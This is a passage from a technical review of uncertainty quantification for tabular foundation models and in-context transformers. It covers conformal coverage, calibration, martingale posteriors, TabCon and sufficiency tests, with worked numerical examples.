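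For tasks with 15, 30 and 50 inputs, coverage approached the 90% target as the context grew and closely followed that of the ridge benchmark. Split conformal prediction varied more from run to run with small contexts. The shortfall with small contexts is at least partly due to rounding. The published rule keeps a candidate outcome z if its residual ranks at most (n + 1)(1 − α) among all n + 1 residuals. Because ranks are whole numbers, this rounds the cutoff down, so coverage is 9/11, or 82%, with ten examples and 89% with 100. Rounding up, as in the split method, would restore the guarantee. The grid of candidate outcomes can also miss extreme outcomes when the context is small.

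The transformer took a median of 0.31 seconds with 50 examples, compared with 0.41 for the ridge benchmark and 0.40 for the split method. With 300 examples, the times were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.43 seconds. The savings are modest because ridge regression is fast to fit. They would be much larger compared with a model that takes minutes to train.

This carries over to other networks only under two conditions. First, the network must treat all n + 1 cases symmetrically. Linear attention without position signals does, but an ordinary language model processes its examples in order, so the guarantee fails unless the user restores the symmetry. Second, the network must not simply copy the outcomes in its input, because then all residuals would be zero for every z and the interval would be unbounded.

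### Marginal and conditional coverage

The conformal guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the probability that the interval contains the outcome when the new case is a random draw from the population. Conditional coverage is the same probability for new cases with a particular input x:

marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α
conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

A doctor treating a 90-year-old patient cares about coverage for patients of that age, which the marginal guarantee does not provide.

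The difference is easy to see in classification, where conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of an interval. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, give an example in which sets with one class contain the right answer 60% of the time, and sets with five classes always do. If a quarter of the sets have one class and the rest have five, marginal coverage is exactly 90%, even though coverage is too low for the one-class sets, which look the most certain.

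No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution and still return useful intervals. A small region around x might contain one case in 10,000. A dataset of 1,000 cases would then have none from this region about 90% of the time. Such a dataset looks the same whether outcomes in the region are near 8 or near 8 million, so an interval guaranteed to work in both situations must include both values. Outcomes could be arbitrarily far away and the region can be arbitrarily small, so the interval must usually be infinitely long. Further assumptions, for example that outcomes change smoothly with x, remove the problem.

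A more modest aim is coverage within a few groups chosen in advance. Calibrating each group separately achieves this, but a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per group, and many more for stable results.

Evidence on tabular models' coverage within groups is mixed. Zhao and colleagues searched each dataset for a slice of the feature space with poor coverage, then measured coverage in that slice on other data. It was lower than marginal coverage for every model, though only slightly for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. Adding conformal calibration did not reliably close the gaps.

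De Melo Costa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion for older models, including the first two versions of TabPFN. They applied conformal prediction with a 90% target to 112 classification datasets, grouped the test cases by the size of their prediction sets, and recorded the coverage of the worst group. This worst-group coverage averaged about 0.50 for foundation models and 0.54 for boosted trees, although the foundation models ranked cases more accurately. On 20 synthetic datasets with heavy noise and poorly separated classes, it averaged 0.61 for foundation models and 0.84 for boosted trees.

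This score may partly penalize accuracy. Suppose a model's top class is right 95% of the time. If every prediction set contained the top class, coverage would be at least 95%, so lowering it to 90% requires leaving some sets empty. Empty sets never contain the right answer, so if they count as a group, the model's score on that dataset is zero. Very small groups also lower the score by chance. The least accurate method in the comparison, nearest neighbours, had the best score at 0.64, which fits this explanation. The study is therefore weak evidence that boosted trees are more trustworthy.

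### Calibrating on the user's own data

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, compared two ways to use 1,536 labelled cases with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, at a 95% coverage target. A user can give the network all of them as context and trust its predictive distribution, or give it 512 and keep 1,024 for calibration.

The prediction regions consist of the outcomes with the highest predicted density. When a distribution has two distinct peaks, the region can be two short, separate intervals. Each calibration case gets a score, which is the total predicted probability of all outcomes at least as likely as the one observed. If the predicted distribution is right, 95% of scores lie below 0.95 at every input. The uncalibrated method therefore uses a threshold of 0.95, while the calibrated method uses the 974th smallest of the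 1,024 scores. In one synthetic example, the threshold needed for 95% coverage was about 0.968.

In the results on three real datasets, the group error is the average distance from 95% coverage across ten groups of similar inputs, weighted by group size.

| Dataset and model | Coverage, uncalibrated | Coverage, calibrated | Group error (points), uncalibrated | Group error (points), calibrated | Change in length |
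|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rankings, TabPFN | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.7 | 1.7 | +26% |
| Journal rankings, TabICL | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.8 | 1.7 | +23% |
| Anime scores, TabPFN | 88.5% | 95.0% | 6.6 | 2.4 | +26% |
| Anime scores, TabICL | 91.4% | 95.0% | 4.2 | 2.5 | +9% |
| Insurance claims, TabPFN | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.2 | 1.5 | +17% |
| Insurance claims, TabICL | 93.8% | 95.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | +11% |

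The uncalibrated regions fell short of their nominal coverage in every case, by up to 6.5 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the nearly correct coverage that Zhao and colleagues found, but they reported medians over 81 datasets, which can hide individual failures, and many of their contexts were larger. The choice of region may also matter, because selecting the outcomes with the highest predicted density favours those whose density the network has overestimated, which lowers coverage.

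After calibration, coverage in a single run still differed from 95% by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone accounts for this, since setting the threshold from 1,024 random scores typically produces an error of about 0.54 points. With 307 calibration cases, the expected error is about 1 point, and Park and colleagues observed close to that on synthetic data. Moving cases from the context to calibration therefore made coverage more dependable but predictions less accurate.

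Synthetic data allow a direct check of conditional coverage, because the true distribution at each input is known. Across nine kinds of data, the average distance from 95% coverage at individual inputs fell from 4.1 to 1.8 points for TabPFN, but only from 2.6 to 2.5 points for TabICL. On one dataset, TabICL's marginal coverage moved closer to the target while its conditional coverage got worse. A single threshold raises or lowers coverage at all inputs together, so it corrects general undercoverage but not differences between inputs.

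Part of TabICL's result comes from its smaller context. When both methods used the same 512 context cases, calibration lowered TabICL's average conditional error from 3.3 to 2.5 points. On data with two well-separated peaks, calibration also shortened TabICL's regions by about a third and lowered their coverage from 98.3% to 94.9% of outcomes.

Park and colleagues also prove a bound on how much coverage varies between inputs when the score is adjusted to have a uniform distribution. Let B(x) be half the total absolute error in the predicted bin probabilities at x, plus the largest single bin probability. Coverage at x then differs from marginal coverage by at most B(x) plus the average of B over all inputs. If TabICL's bin probabilities, which are 0.001 each, were off by a total of 0.04 at every input, the difference would be at most 4.2 percentage points. A user cannot compute this bound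 without knowing the true distribution, but it shows that a better predictive distribution gives more even coverage.

### Calibrating on other tasks

A user with only a few labelled cases cannot spare any for calibration. One alternative is to calibrate on other tasks, as in Lin's master's thesis, *Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning* (2026). Lin trained transformers on simulated regression tasks. For each experiment, Lin drew 1,600 new tasks, each with its own context and one query, and used the residuals from 800 of them to set the interval widths for the other 800.

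The method, SpeedCP, is meant to improve conditional coverage. It replaces the single threshold with a smooth function of the query, so intervals can be wider where residuals tend to be larger. Its guarantee is weaker than exact conditional coverage. It applies to coverage averaged over inputs with smoothly varying weights, and it allows an error that depends on how strongly the method smooths.

Across 44 combinations of network, task type, noise level and number of inputs, average coverage ranged from 93.1% to 96.1% against a target of 95%. With 800 calibration and 800 test tasks, chance gives a standard error of about 1.1 points at any one context length, so this spread does not indicate a fault. Lin ran each experiment with a single random seed and reported only coverage averaged over all queries. The results therefore confirm the marginal guarantee but do not show whether SpeedCP improved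 conditional coverage.

The widths varied far more than the coverage. On linear tasks with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the largest network's intervals shrank from 3.69 to 0.59 as the context grew from one example to 80. The smallest network learned nothing from its examples, and its intervals became 3% wider. Lin proves that the average width of the ideal interval is at most

2 × (noise quantile) + 2 × (root mean squared error of the estimated function)

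For the largest network, this gives a width of 0.39 + 0.22 = 0.61, close to the observed 0.59. The 0.39 is the width that would remain even if the network identified the function exactly. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, more examples narrowed the intervals little or not at all on most types of task.

Harder tasks also produced wide intervals. For functions defined by random decision trees, intervals were nine times as wide with 100 inputs as with 10, while coverage stayed at 94.5%. Lin also gave regression data to pretrained language models as text. With 20 or more inputs, the models' errors on linear and quadratic tasks were about as large as those of a constant guess. Conformal intervals around such predictions would be valid but too wide to be of much use.

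When calibration uses other tasks, the exchangeable units are whole tasks, so the user's task must be a random draw from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Calibration within one dataset doesn't need this assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over tasks, and coverage can differ between them. Suppose the network predicts the mean perfectly, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in half of all tasks and 0.5 in the other half. A common half-width of 0.82 gives 95% coverage overall, but nearly 100% on the less noisy tasks and 90% on the noisier ones. Lin's threshold could not correct this difference because it depends on the query and not on the context, which contains the information about how noisy the task is.

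## Uncertainty about an estimated quantity

Calibration and conformal prediction concern the next outcome. A scientist estimating a success rate, an average or a regression coefficient wants an interval for that quantity, but even a perfectly calibrated prediction from a network does not provide one.

### Coins with the same prediction

With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, θ, 7 heads in 10 tosses give a Beta(8, 4) posterior. For a second coin with the same prior, 799 heads in 1,198 tosses give a Beta(800, 400) posterior. Both posteriors have a mean of 2/3, so an ideal network outputs a 2/3 probability of heads for the next toss of either coin. But the 95% credible interval for θ runs from 0.39 to 0.89 for the first coin and from 0.64 to 0.69 for the second.

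Knowing the number of tosses helps but is not enough, because the standard deviation of θ also depends on the prior. If the developer had trained the network on a Beta(10, 10) prior and all ten tosses came up heads, the posterior would be Beta(20, 10). The prediction would again be 2/3, but the standard deviation of θ would be 0.085, compared with 0.131 for Beta(8, 4).

The predictions from these posteriors respond differently to new data. One more head raises the prediction from 0.667 to 0.692 under Beta(8, 4) and to 0.677 under Beta(20, 10), but by only 0.0003 under Beta(800, 400). Several methods therefore use a sequence of predictions instead of a single one.

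A network trained with squared error reveals even less, because it outputs only a mean. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two regression coefficients and a single observation, y = 1 at x = (1, 1). It compares a normal prior with one that favours coefficients at or near zero. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) under both priors, so the prediction at the new input (1, −1) is 0 in both cases. But the predictive distribution has one peak under the normal prior and two under the other, where it is likely that only one of the coefficients matters.

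### Simulating the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that anyone who had observed the whole population would know the quantity exactly. Uncertainty then comes from the observations that are missing, and a predictive distribution can fill them in:

1. Draw the next outcome from the predictive distribution.
2. Add it to the dataset and update the prediction.
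3. Repeat until the dataset is very large.
4. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed dataset.
5. Go back to the original data and run the whole simulation again, many times.

The distribution of the results is called the martingale posterior. The user can choose any quantity in step 4, such as a median or a regression coefficient, and does not have to write down a prior.

For the coin with 7 heads in ten tosses, the simulation works like an urn with 8 red balls and 4 black ones. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles at some value in each run, and across runs these values follow the Beta(8, 4) distribution. The urn for the other coin starts with 1,200 balls, so the share hardly moves and the runs end close together.

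A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that the martingale posterior is the ordinary posterior if the predictions come from Bayes' rule. Fong and colleagues checked this with ten observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean. After 1,000 simulated observations per run, the distribution of the results was very close to the exact posterior.

For other predictors, the martingale property (the current prediction equals the expected prediction after one more observation) ensures that the predictions in each run converge and that their limits average to the starting prediction across runs. The simulation therefore adds spread but no bias. Without this property, errors can build up. The predictor described earlier, whose probability of heads rises from 0.67 to 0.70 after one simulated toss, might drift much further over hundreds of tosses.

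The ordinary bootstrap also simulates data, but from an urn that never changes. It draws ten tosses with replacement from the observed ten, recomputes the estimate and repeats. The spread of these estimates shows how much the estimate would vary between datasets. For the share of heads, the bootstrap standard deviation is 0.145. An urn that starts with 7 red and 3 black balls and grows as before gives 0.138, so the two methods nearly agree in this simple case. Fong and colleagues point out that the growing urn is the Bayesian bootstrap, a method from 1981.

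Direct simulation also works with small transformers trained on a simple prior. Aswadi and colleagues prompted a network trained on coin tosses with 5 heads in 32 tosses and generated many continuations. The shares of heads in these continuations closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). With an empty prompt, they followed the uniform prior used in training, so the method can reveal a model's implicit prior. In similar experiments, Ye and colleagues found that a transformer built to treat its examples symmetrically produced better posteriors than a standard one with 41 times as many parameters.

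### Obstacles for tabular models

The predictions of a PFN trained on a complicated prior need not have the martingale property, as the tests described earlier found for language models. The simulation is also slow. A transformer's attention compares every row with every other, so one pass over n rows takes on the order of n² operations, and simulating N rows one at a time takes on the order of N³. Simulating ten times as many rows therefore takes about 1,000 times as long.

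The third problem is that a PFN predicts the outcome for given features but does not generate the features of the next row. Fong and colleagues proposed simulating the features as well, but Nagler and Rügamer consider this impractical beyond about five features.

### A copula update that starts from the network

Nagler and Rügamer avoid all three problems by using the PFN only once. They fix the features at the value x of interest and start from the PFN's predictive distribution there. They then make every later update with a simple formula that has the martingale property.

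Let P(y) be the current probability that the outcome is at most y, and let z be an outcome drawn from this distribution. The update is

P_new(y) = (1 − α) P(y) + α H(P(y), P(z))

H(u, v) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u) − ρ Φ⁻¹(v)) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the learning rate α sets the step size. The function H comes from a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence between two variables. With ρ = 0.99, the value Nagler and Rügamer use, H is close to 0 for y below z and close to 1 for y above z, so the update shifts some probability towards the simulated outcome.

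For the prompt with three observations, the ideal predictive distribution at x = 4 has its median at 8.0, so P(8.0) = 0.5. Suppose the simulated outcome is 7.62, which is at the 30th percentile. With α = 0.1, P(8.0) becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, and the median moves down. An outcome at the 70th percentile would have lowered P(8.0) to 0.45. These changes average to zero because the simulated outcome's percentile, P(z), is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of H(u, v) over a uniform v is u.

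**The learning rate.** After i observations, the learning rate is (2/(i + 1))^β. If β = 1, the spread of the resulting posterior shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for a coin. Flexible regression methods learn more slowly, because few rows lie close to any particular x. Nagler and Rügamer therefore set

β = ½ + 2/(1.1d + 4)

where d is the number of features. Replacing 1.1 with 1 would match the best possible rate for a smooth regression function. The slightly larger factor widens the intervals to allow for bias. With ten features, the spread shrinks like n^(−0.133), so halving it takes about 180 times as much data, whereas with β = 1 it would take four times as much.

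**The truncation correction.** A simulation must stop after some number of steps N, which makes the spread too small by a factor of about

C = √(1 − (1 + N/n)^(1 − 2β))

With 200 rows, ten features and 1,000 steps, C is about 0.62, so the intervals would be almost 40% too short. Dividing the learning rate by C corrects this, though the algorithm caps the rate at 1. With the correction, Nagler and Rügamer need only 50 steps in each of 50 runs.

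They prove that the simulated distribution converges if the starting distribution is continuous. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit P_∞ satisfies

|P_∞(y) − P₀(y)| ≤ √(2^(1 + 2β) log(2/δ) / (2β − 1)) × n^(½ − β)

where P₀ is the network's prediction. This describes how the spread shrinks, but it is too loose to use as an interval. With 1,000 rows, ten features and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 3.2, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

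Because the updates have the martingale property, the posterior stays centred on P₀, and any bias in the network's prediction carries over to the interval. A later section covers a correction to the posterior for treatment effects. Coverage fell when Nagler and Rügamer narrowed the starting distribution and rose when they widened it.

The method also has a limitation related to the coin example. It uses only the predictive distribution at x, the number of rows, and the number of features. Two tables that match on all three get the same interval, even if one has hundreds of rows near x and the other has none. The learning-rate formula, rather than the network, therefore supplies the part of the uncertainty that the predictive distribution does not determine.

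In simulations with a 90% target, coverage was close to 90% but fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 rows. The true quantiles are unknown for the eight real datasets, so Nagler and Rügamer gave the method 20% of the rows and treated the predictions of a second PFN, fitted to the other 80%, as the truth. For the 90th percentile of the outcome, TabPFN's intervals had 79% to 99% coverage, compared with 57% to 90% for the bootstrap. This comparison cannot detect a bias that both PFNs share.

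### Keeping TabPFN in the simulation

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, accept the extra computation of repeated passes and use TabPFN for every simulated outcome. They draw the features of each new row at random from the existing rows, sample its outcome from TabPFN, and add the row to the table, usually repeating this for 500 rows. They then fit a linear or logistic regression to the completed table. Repeating the whole simulation 100 times gives a posterior for the regression coefficients that would best fit the whole population.

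This works only if the coefficients converge as the simulation continues, which nobody can prove for TabPFN. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2025) proposed a condition that is weaker than the martingale property and allows some drift, as long as the total drift is finite. Ng and colleagues found signs that TabPFN violates even this condition, though numerical error made the test inconclusive. They therefore recommend plotting the distance between the original and simulated coefficients as the table grows. In most of their 30 set-ups, the average distance levelled off within 500 steps, and the slower ones needed up to 1,000. A few simulations diverged, typically when the original dataset had little variety.

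Joint 95% regions for all coefficients contained the true values in 90% to 100% of datasets for linear regression and 78% to 100% for logistic regression, depending on the set-up, with 100 datasets per set-up. Coverage was lowest on simulated data. The Bayesian bootstrap's regions contained the true values only 46% to 66% of the time on simulated linear regressions with 20 rows.

How TabMGP compares with conventional Bayesian inference depends on the prior. On a wine dataset with 40 coefficients and 200 rows, TabMGP had 93% coverage and the main Bayesian baseline only 9%. But that baseline was overconfident because its prior was centred on the estimate from the same data. With a diffuse prior, Bayesian inference had 98% coverage, and its regions were three times as large as TabMGP's by Ng and colleagues' measure, the total variance of the coefficients. TabMGP therefore gives smaller regions,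 but its coverage is less certain.

Ng and colleagues also tried a copula method, adapted from Nagler and Rügamer, that starts from TabPFN. Its coverage on the real linear regressions ranged from 17% to 100%. The original method targets the outcome distribution at one input rather than regression coefficients, so these results do not test it directly.

TabMGP is much slower than the conventional Bayesian software, which finished in under a minute. A single posterior draw took about 70 seconds for categorical outcomes and 200 seconds for continuous ones, so 100 draws for a continuous outcome take more than five hours unless they run in parallel.

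### Measuring how much past predictions moved

The response of a prediction to new data can also be measured on the data already observed, without any simulation. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, feed the network the first row, then the first two rows, and so on, and record its prediction each time. Let g_k be the predicted probability of an event after k rows. The posterior for the event's true probability is then approximately normal, with mean g_n and variance V/n, where

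V = (1/n) Σ k² (g_k − g_{k−1})²

The factor k² offsets the shrinking of updates as data accumulate. With a uniform prior on a coin, each update equals the prediction error (the latest outcome minus the previous prediction) divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k roughly recovers the prediction error, whose square averages about θ(1 − θ). The variance is therefore about θ(1 − θ)/n, the usual formula for a proportion.

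With few observations, the approximation is rough and depends on their order. For seven heads in ten tosses, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.112 if the order is HHTHHTHHTH and 0.120 if all the heads come first. The exact value is 0.131. With 200 tosses and a trained transformer, the approximation closely matched the exact posterior. Fortini and colleagues also give a version that does not depend on the order in this way, but its intervals are usually wider.

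The theorem behind the method allows the predictions to drift if the drifts cancel out or fade quickly enough. Small transformers trained on coin tosses appeared to meet these conditions. Fortini and colleagues did not test the conditions on TabPFN, because random error in the simulations would hide the signal. They also had to assume that the uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, much faster than the n^(−0.133) that Nagler and Rügamer assume for ten features. The rates differ partly because they serve different aims, as the faster one matches the variation that Nagler measured in TabPFN's predictions, while the slower one also allows for bias.

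Fortini and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with ten features, using TabPFN each time. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals at individual inputs, with the average width in brackets.

| Outcome | Rows | Past updates | Bootstrap | Copula method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
| Linear, normal noise | 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
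| Poisson counts | 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

With only 50 datasets per row of the table, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the copula method clearly failed on counts. Its convergence result requires a continuous starting distribution, whereas counts are whole numbers. The intervals from past updates became wider on counts as data increased, although the uncertainty should shrink. Bands meant to contain all the test points at once were also unreliable in small samples. At 200 rows, the bands from past updates had 88% coverage on the linear data and 48% on the counts.

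The method is also weak far from the data. In two of the classification examples, TabPFN returned to roughly equal probabilities for all classes there, whatever the context. Such a prediction hardly changes as rows are added, so the method gives low epistemic uncertainty where the data contain the least information. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help a search that should stay close to known examples, such as one for stable molecules. But it would mislead a scientist extrapolating beyond the data.

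### Training a network to output confidence intervals

TabCon, which Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) present in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, moves the work into training. In simulated data, the developer knows the true regression function f, and therefore also the error of any estimate. TabCon takes its estimate f̂(x) from a frozen copy of TabPFN-3 and trains additional components to predict the distribution of the error f̂(x) − f(x). If Q(p) is the p-th quantile of this distribution, the 95% interval is

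f̂(x) − Q(0.975) to f̂(x) − Q(0.025)

For example, suppose the estimate is 8.0 and the predicted error lies between −0.6 and 0.9 with 95% probability. The interval then runs from 7.1 to 8.6. It extends further below the estimate than above it because overestimates are likely to be larger than underestimates.

The developers trained the first component on 50,000 simulated datasets of all kinds. Its intervals are too short on some kinds of data and too long on others, so they trained two specialist components, one for each problem. A router network chooses two of the three components for each dataset and mixes their distributions. They trained the router by reinforcement learning on another 100,000 datasets, rewarding short intervals and penalizing wrong coverage.

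The table shows coverage at a 95% target, with the average interval length in brackets. All four methods use TabPFN-3, and the martingale posterior is the copula method of Nagler and Rügamer.

| Test data | TabCon | Martingale posterior | Prediction interval | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% (2.68) | 93.7% (3.96) | 97.9% (4.03) | 59.4% (0.92) |
| Function types not used in training | 95.3% (1.93) | 93.5% (2.07) | 97.0% (2.18) | 68.2% (0.81) |
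| Stress tests | 95.6% (1.86) | 97.3% (3.27) | 99.0% (3.21) | 69.7% (0.67) |
| Real features, simulated outcomes | 96.5% (1.07) | 98.2% (2.41) | 99.5% (2.65) | 73.3% (0.41) |

Prediction intervals are wide because they account for the noise in a single outcome. Their coverage figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes them in one place as intervals for the regression function and in another as intervals scored against the outcomes.

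The martingale posterior's intervals are almost as wide as the prediction intervals, probably because of the learning rate. The standard test includes tables with up to 160 features. With 160 features, the formula for β implies that going from 10 rows to 1,000 narrows the interval by only about 5%.

The bootstrap's intervals are far too short. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies but not its bias, which is how far it is off on average. A bias of 1.7 standard deviations would by itself reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 60%. Nagler and Rügamer also attribute the bootstrap's poor results in their tests to bias. Ye, Gong and colleagues suggest instead that TabPFN is so nonlinear that resampling does not reproduce the true variation of its estimates. The severity of the problem depends on the data and the target, since the bootstrap had 85% to 94% coverage in tests by Fortini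 and colleagues. The TabCon comparison also used only 50 resamples, which makes the ends of an interval imprecise.

TabCon needs about 0.2 seconds per dataset. The martingale posterior took 25% to 108% longer and the bootstrap about 50 times as long.

The paper proves that the interval has 95% coverage only when Q contains the true quantiles of the error over repeated datasets from one fixed task. This result follows almost directly from the definition of a quantile. A user doesn't have these quantiles, because they depend on the unknown function f.

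In the earlier example with ten observations from a normal distribution, suppose the estimate is the posterior mean under a standard normal prior and the true mean μ is 3. Over repeated datasets, the estimate is on average 0.27 too low, with a standard deviation of 0.29. An interval that uses the true quantiles of the estimate's error shifts upwards by 0.27 and has exactly 95% coverage. But the correction depends on μ, and at μ = −3 the interval would have to shift downwards instead.

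A network trained on simulated errors takes only the dataset as input. Its best prediction of the error is an average over all the tasks that could have produced that dataset, weighted by the training prior. In this example, the average error is zero, so the network would return the ordinary credible interval, which has 86% coverage at μ = 3. The ideal target of TabCon's first training stage is therefore a Bayesian credible interval, which has the right coverage on average over simulated tasks. The reinforcement-learning stage puts extra weight on datasets with the worst coverage, which should make coverage more even but doesn't guarantee it for a particular task.

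TabCon's coverage varied around the averages in the table, from 92.3% to 99.4% across the 13 datasets with real features and from 94.0% to 98.4% across the stress tests. Each of these figures is an average over many simulated functions, so coverage for a single function could be lower. All the tests used simulated outcomes, because measuring the coverage of a regression function requires knowing the function.

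## Sufficiency: whether the network keeps what the data say

A network can infer an unknown quantity well only if its computation keeps the information in the data about that quantity. Statisticians call this property sufficiency. A statistic is anything computed from the data, and it is sufficient for a parameter if the distribution of the data, given the statistic's value, does not depend on the parameter.

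For ten tosses of a coin with probability θ of heads, the number of heads is sufficient for θ. Given 7 heads, each of the 120 possible sequences has probability 1/120 whatever the value of θ, so the order of the tosses adds no information about θ.

The factorization theorem gives an easier check. A statistic S is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

p(data | θ) = g(S, θ) × h(data)

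where h does not involve θ. For n tosses with k heads, the likelihood is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on the data only through k and n. For n normal observations with sample mean ȳ, the likelihood is proportional to

σ⁻ⁿ exp(−[n(ȳ − μ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²] / 2σ²)

so the sample mean and variance are jointly sufficient for μ and σ. If σ is known, the part with Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² moves into h, and the mean alone is sufficient.

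Which statistics are sufficient depends on the model. The datasets (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) both have mean 2 and variance 3, so they lead to the same inferences under a normal model. If the data instead follow a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, the most likely centre is 2.84 for the first dataset and 1.16 for the second.

### Minimal, Bayesian and predictive sufficiency

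The full dataset is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not imply compression. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. For ten coin tosses, the number of heads in the first five and the number in the last five are together sufficient, but only the total is minimal.

In the Bayesian sense, a statistic is sufficient if the posterior depends on the data only through it. Every classical sufficient statistic meets this definition, because the part of the likelihood that doesn't involve the parameter cancels in Bayes' rule. Under a narrow prior, a statistic can be sufficient even if it keeps less of the data. For example, if the prior contains only two equally likely coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior odds in favor of the second coin are 4 to the power of heads minus tails, so that difference is sufficient.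 Seven heads in ten tosses and four heads in four tosses then give the same posterior, whereas under a uniform prior they give Beta(8, 4) and Beta(5, 1).

A network trained on few tasks can discard information that a new task would require. Gibson and colleagues used linear decoders to examine the task vector in their memorizing networks and found no sign that training had shaped it to store the sequence's transition frequencies. The vector may instead store a compressed posterior over the training chains.

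Predictive sufficiency concerns future data. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, define a summary as predictively sufficient if

p(next | data) = p(next | S)

They point out that this is equivalent to ordinary sufficiency when the data are exchangeable. The equivalence holds only if the summary is enough to predict all future outcomes, because predicting just the next one can require less information. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the next toss has a 2/3 probability of heads after either 7 heads in 10 tosses or 799 in 1,198, so that number is enough to predict the next toss. But the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.462 in the first case and 0.445 in the second. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the stricter notion, which treats two sequences as equivalent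 only if they imply the same probabilities for all future tokens.

Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on normal, coin-toss and exponential data. Linear probes recovered the sufficient statistics from the network's final activations, even for data drawn from a different prior. After ten normal observations, the activations contained the exact tenth value but only rough information about the other nine, as one would expect if the network were summarizing the data.

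A network can also retain information that cannot be recovered from its next prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers trained on random walks that must reach a target after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time are sufficient for predicting the rest of the walk. In one version, obstacles give three positions identical next-step probabilities but different longer-term futures. Probes recovered position and time immediately after the attention layer, and later layers converted them into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without a separate stage for representing position and time.

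### Same statistic, same answer

Sufficiency leads to a test that needs only the network's outputs. If two contexts D and D′ have the same sufficient statistic, then

p(t | D) ∝ p(t) g(S, t) h(D)

and the factor h(D) disappears when the posterior is normalized. The posteriors for D and D′ are equal, so a Bayesian network must return the same answer for both, whatever its prior.

For a line through the origin with known noise, the sufficient statistics are Σxᵢyᵢ and Σxᵢ². In the prompt with three observations, these are 28.5 and 14. Changing the outcomes from 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2 to 3.1, 4.9 and 5.2 leaves both sums unchanged, so the ideal prediction at x = 4 is still 8.0, even though the new points lie much farther from the line. If the noise level is unknown, Σyᵢ² matters too, and the extra scatter should widen the interval.

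The tester therefore has to know the statistical model. TabPFN's prior covers many noise levels and function shapes, and nobody can write down a small sufficient statistic for it. Reordering the rows is one of the few versions of the test that remain valid.

The test also detects only networks that respond to irrelevant details, so a network that returned 0.5 for every context would pass. Detecting lost information requires comparing the network's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the data.

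### Testing networks that make decisions

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, applied the test to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Their main network maps past choices and rewards to a probability for each option. It is trained on simulated problems labeled with the best option, so its ideal output is the posterior probability that each option is best. Thompson sampling, a classical strategy, chooses an option at random with these probabilities.

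In the main setting there are five options, whose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sufficient statistic consists of the number of times the agent chose each option and that option's total reward. Chen and colleagues changed the contexts in two ways that preserve it:

- **Sorting** puts the choices in order of increasing reward.
- **Replacement** gives each option new rewards with the same total. For example, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 could become 0.9, 0.0 and 0.6.

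The tests also covered rewards of 0 or 1, for which sorting is the only possible change, and rewards that depend linearly on known features of each option. Each test compared the network's outputs before and after the change on 5,000 simulated problems. The network failed every test at context lengths from 25 to 500, and the largest p-value was 0.0002. Two variants that also predict rewards failed every test too.

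After the researchers redesigned the network to ignore order, sorting had no effect, but replacement still changed the outputs, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures. Despite these failures, one variant performed almost as well as Thompson sampling on the problems with normal rewards.

The p-values do not show how large the changes were. With 5,000 pairs, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ means that the average change is about half the standard deviation of the individual changes, but the average and the standard deviation could both be very small. The altered contexts were also unusual, so training hardly constrains the network on them. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, almost twice as variable as the real noise, and rewards almost never arrive in ascending order by chance.

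The researchers needed unusual contexts because they tested whether the average change was zero. If the altered contexts had the same distribution as the originals, the average would be zero by symmetry for any network. Testing the average absolute change would avoid this problem. One could then take contexts from a random policy and redraw the rewards with the correct noise level, holding each option's total fixed, so that the altered contexts would be as typical as the originals.

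### Two tasks with a known best rule

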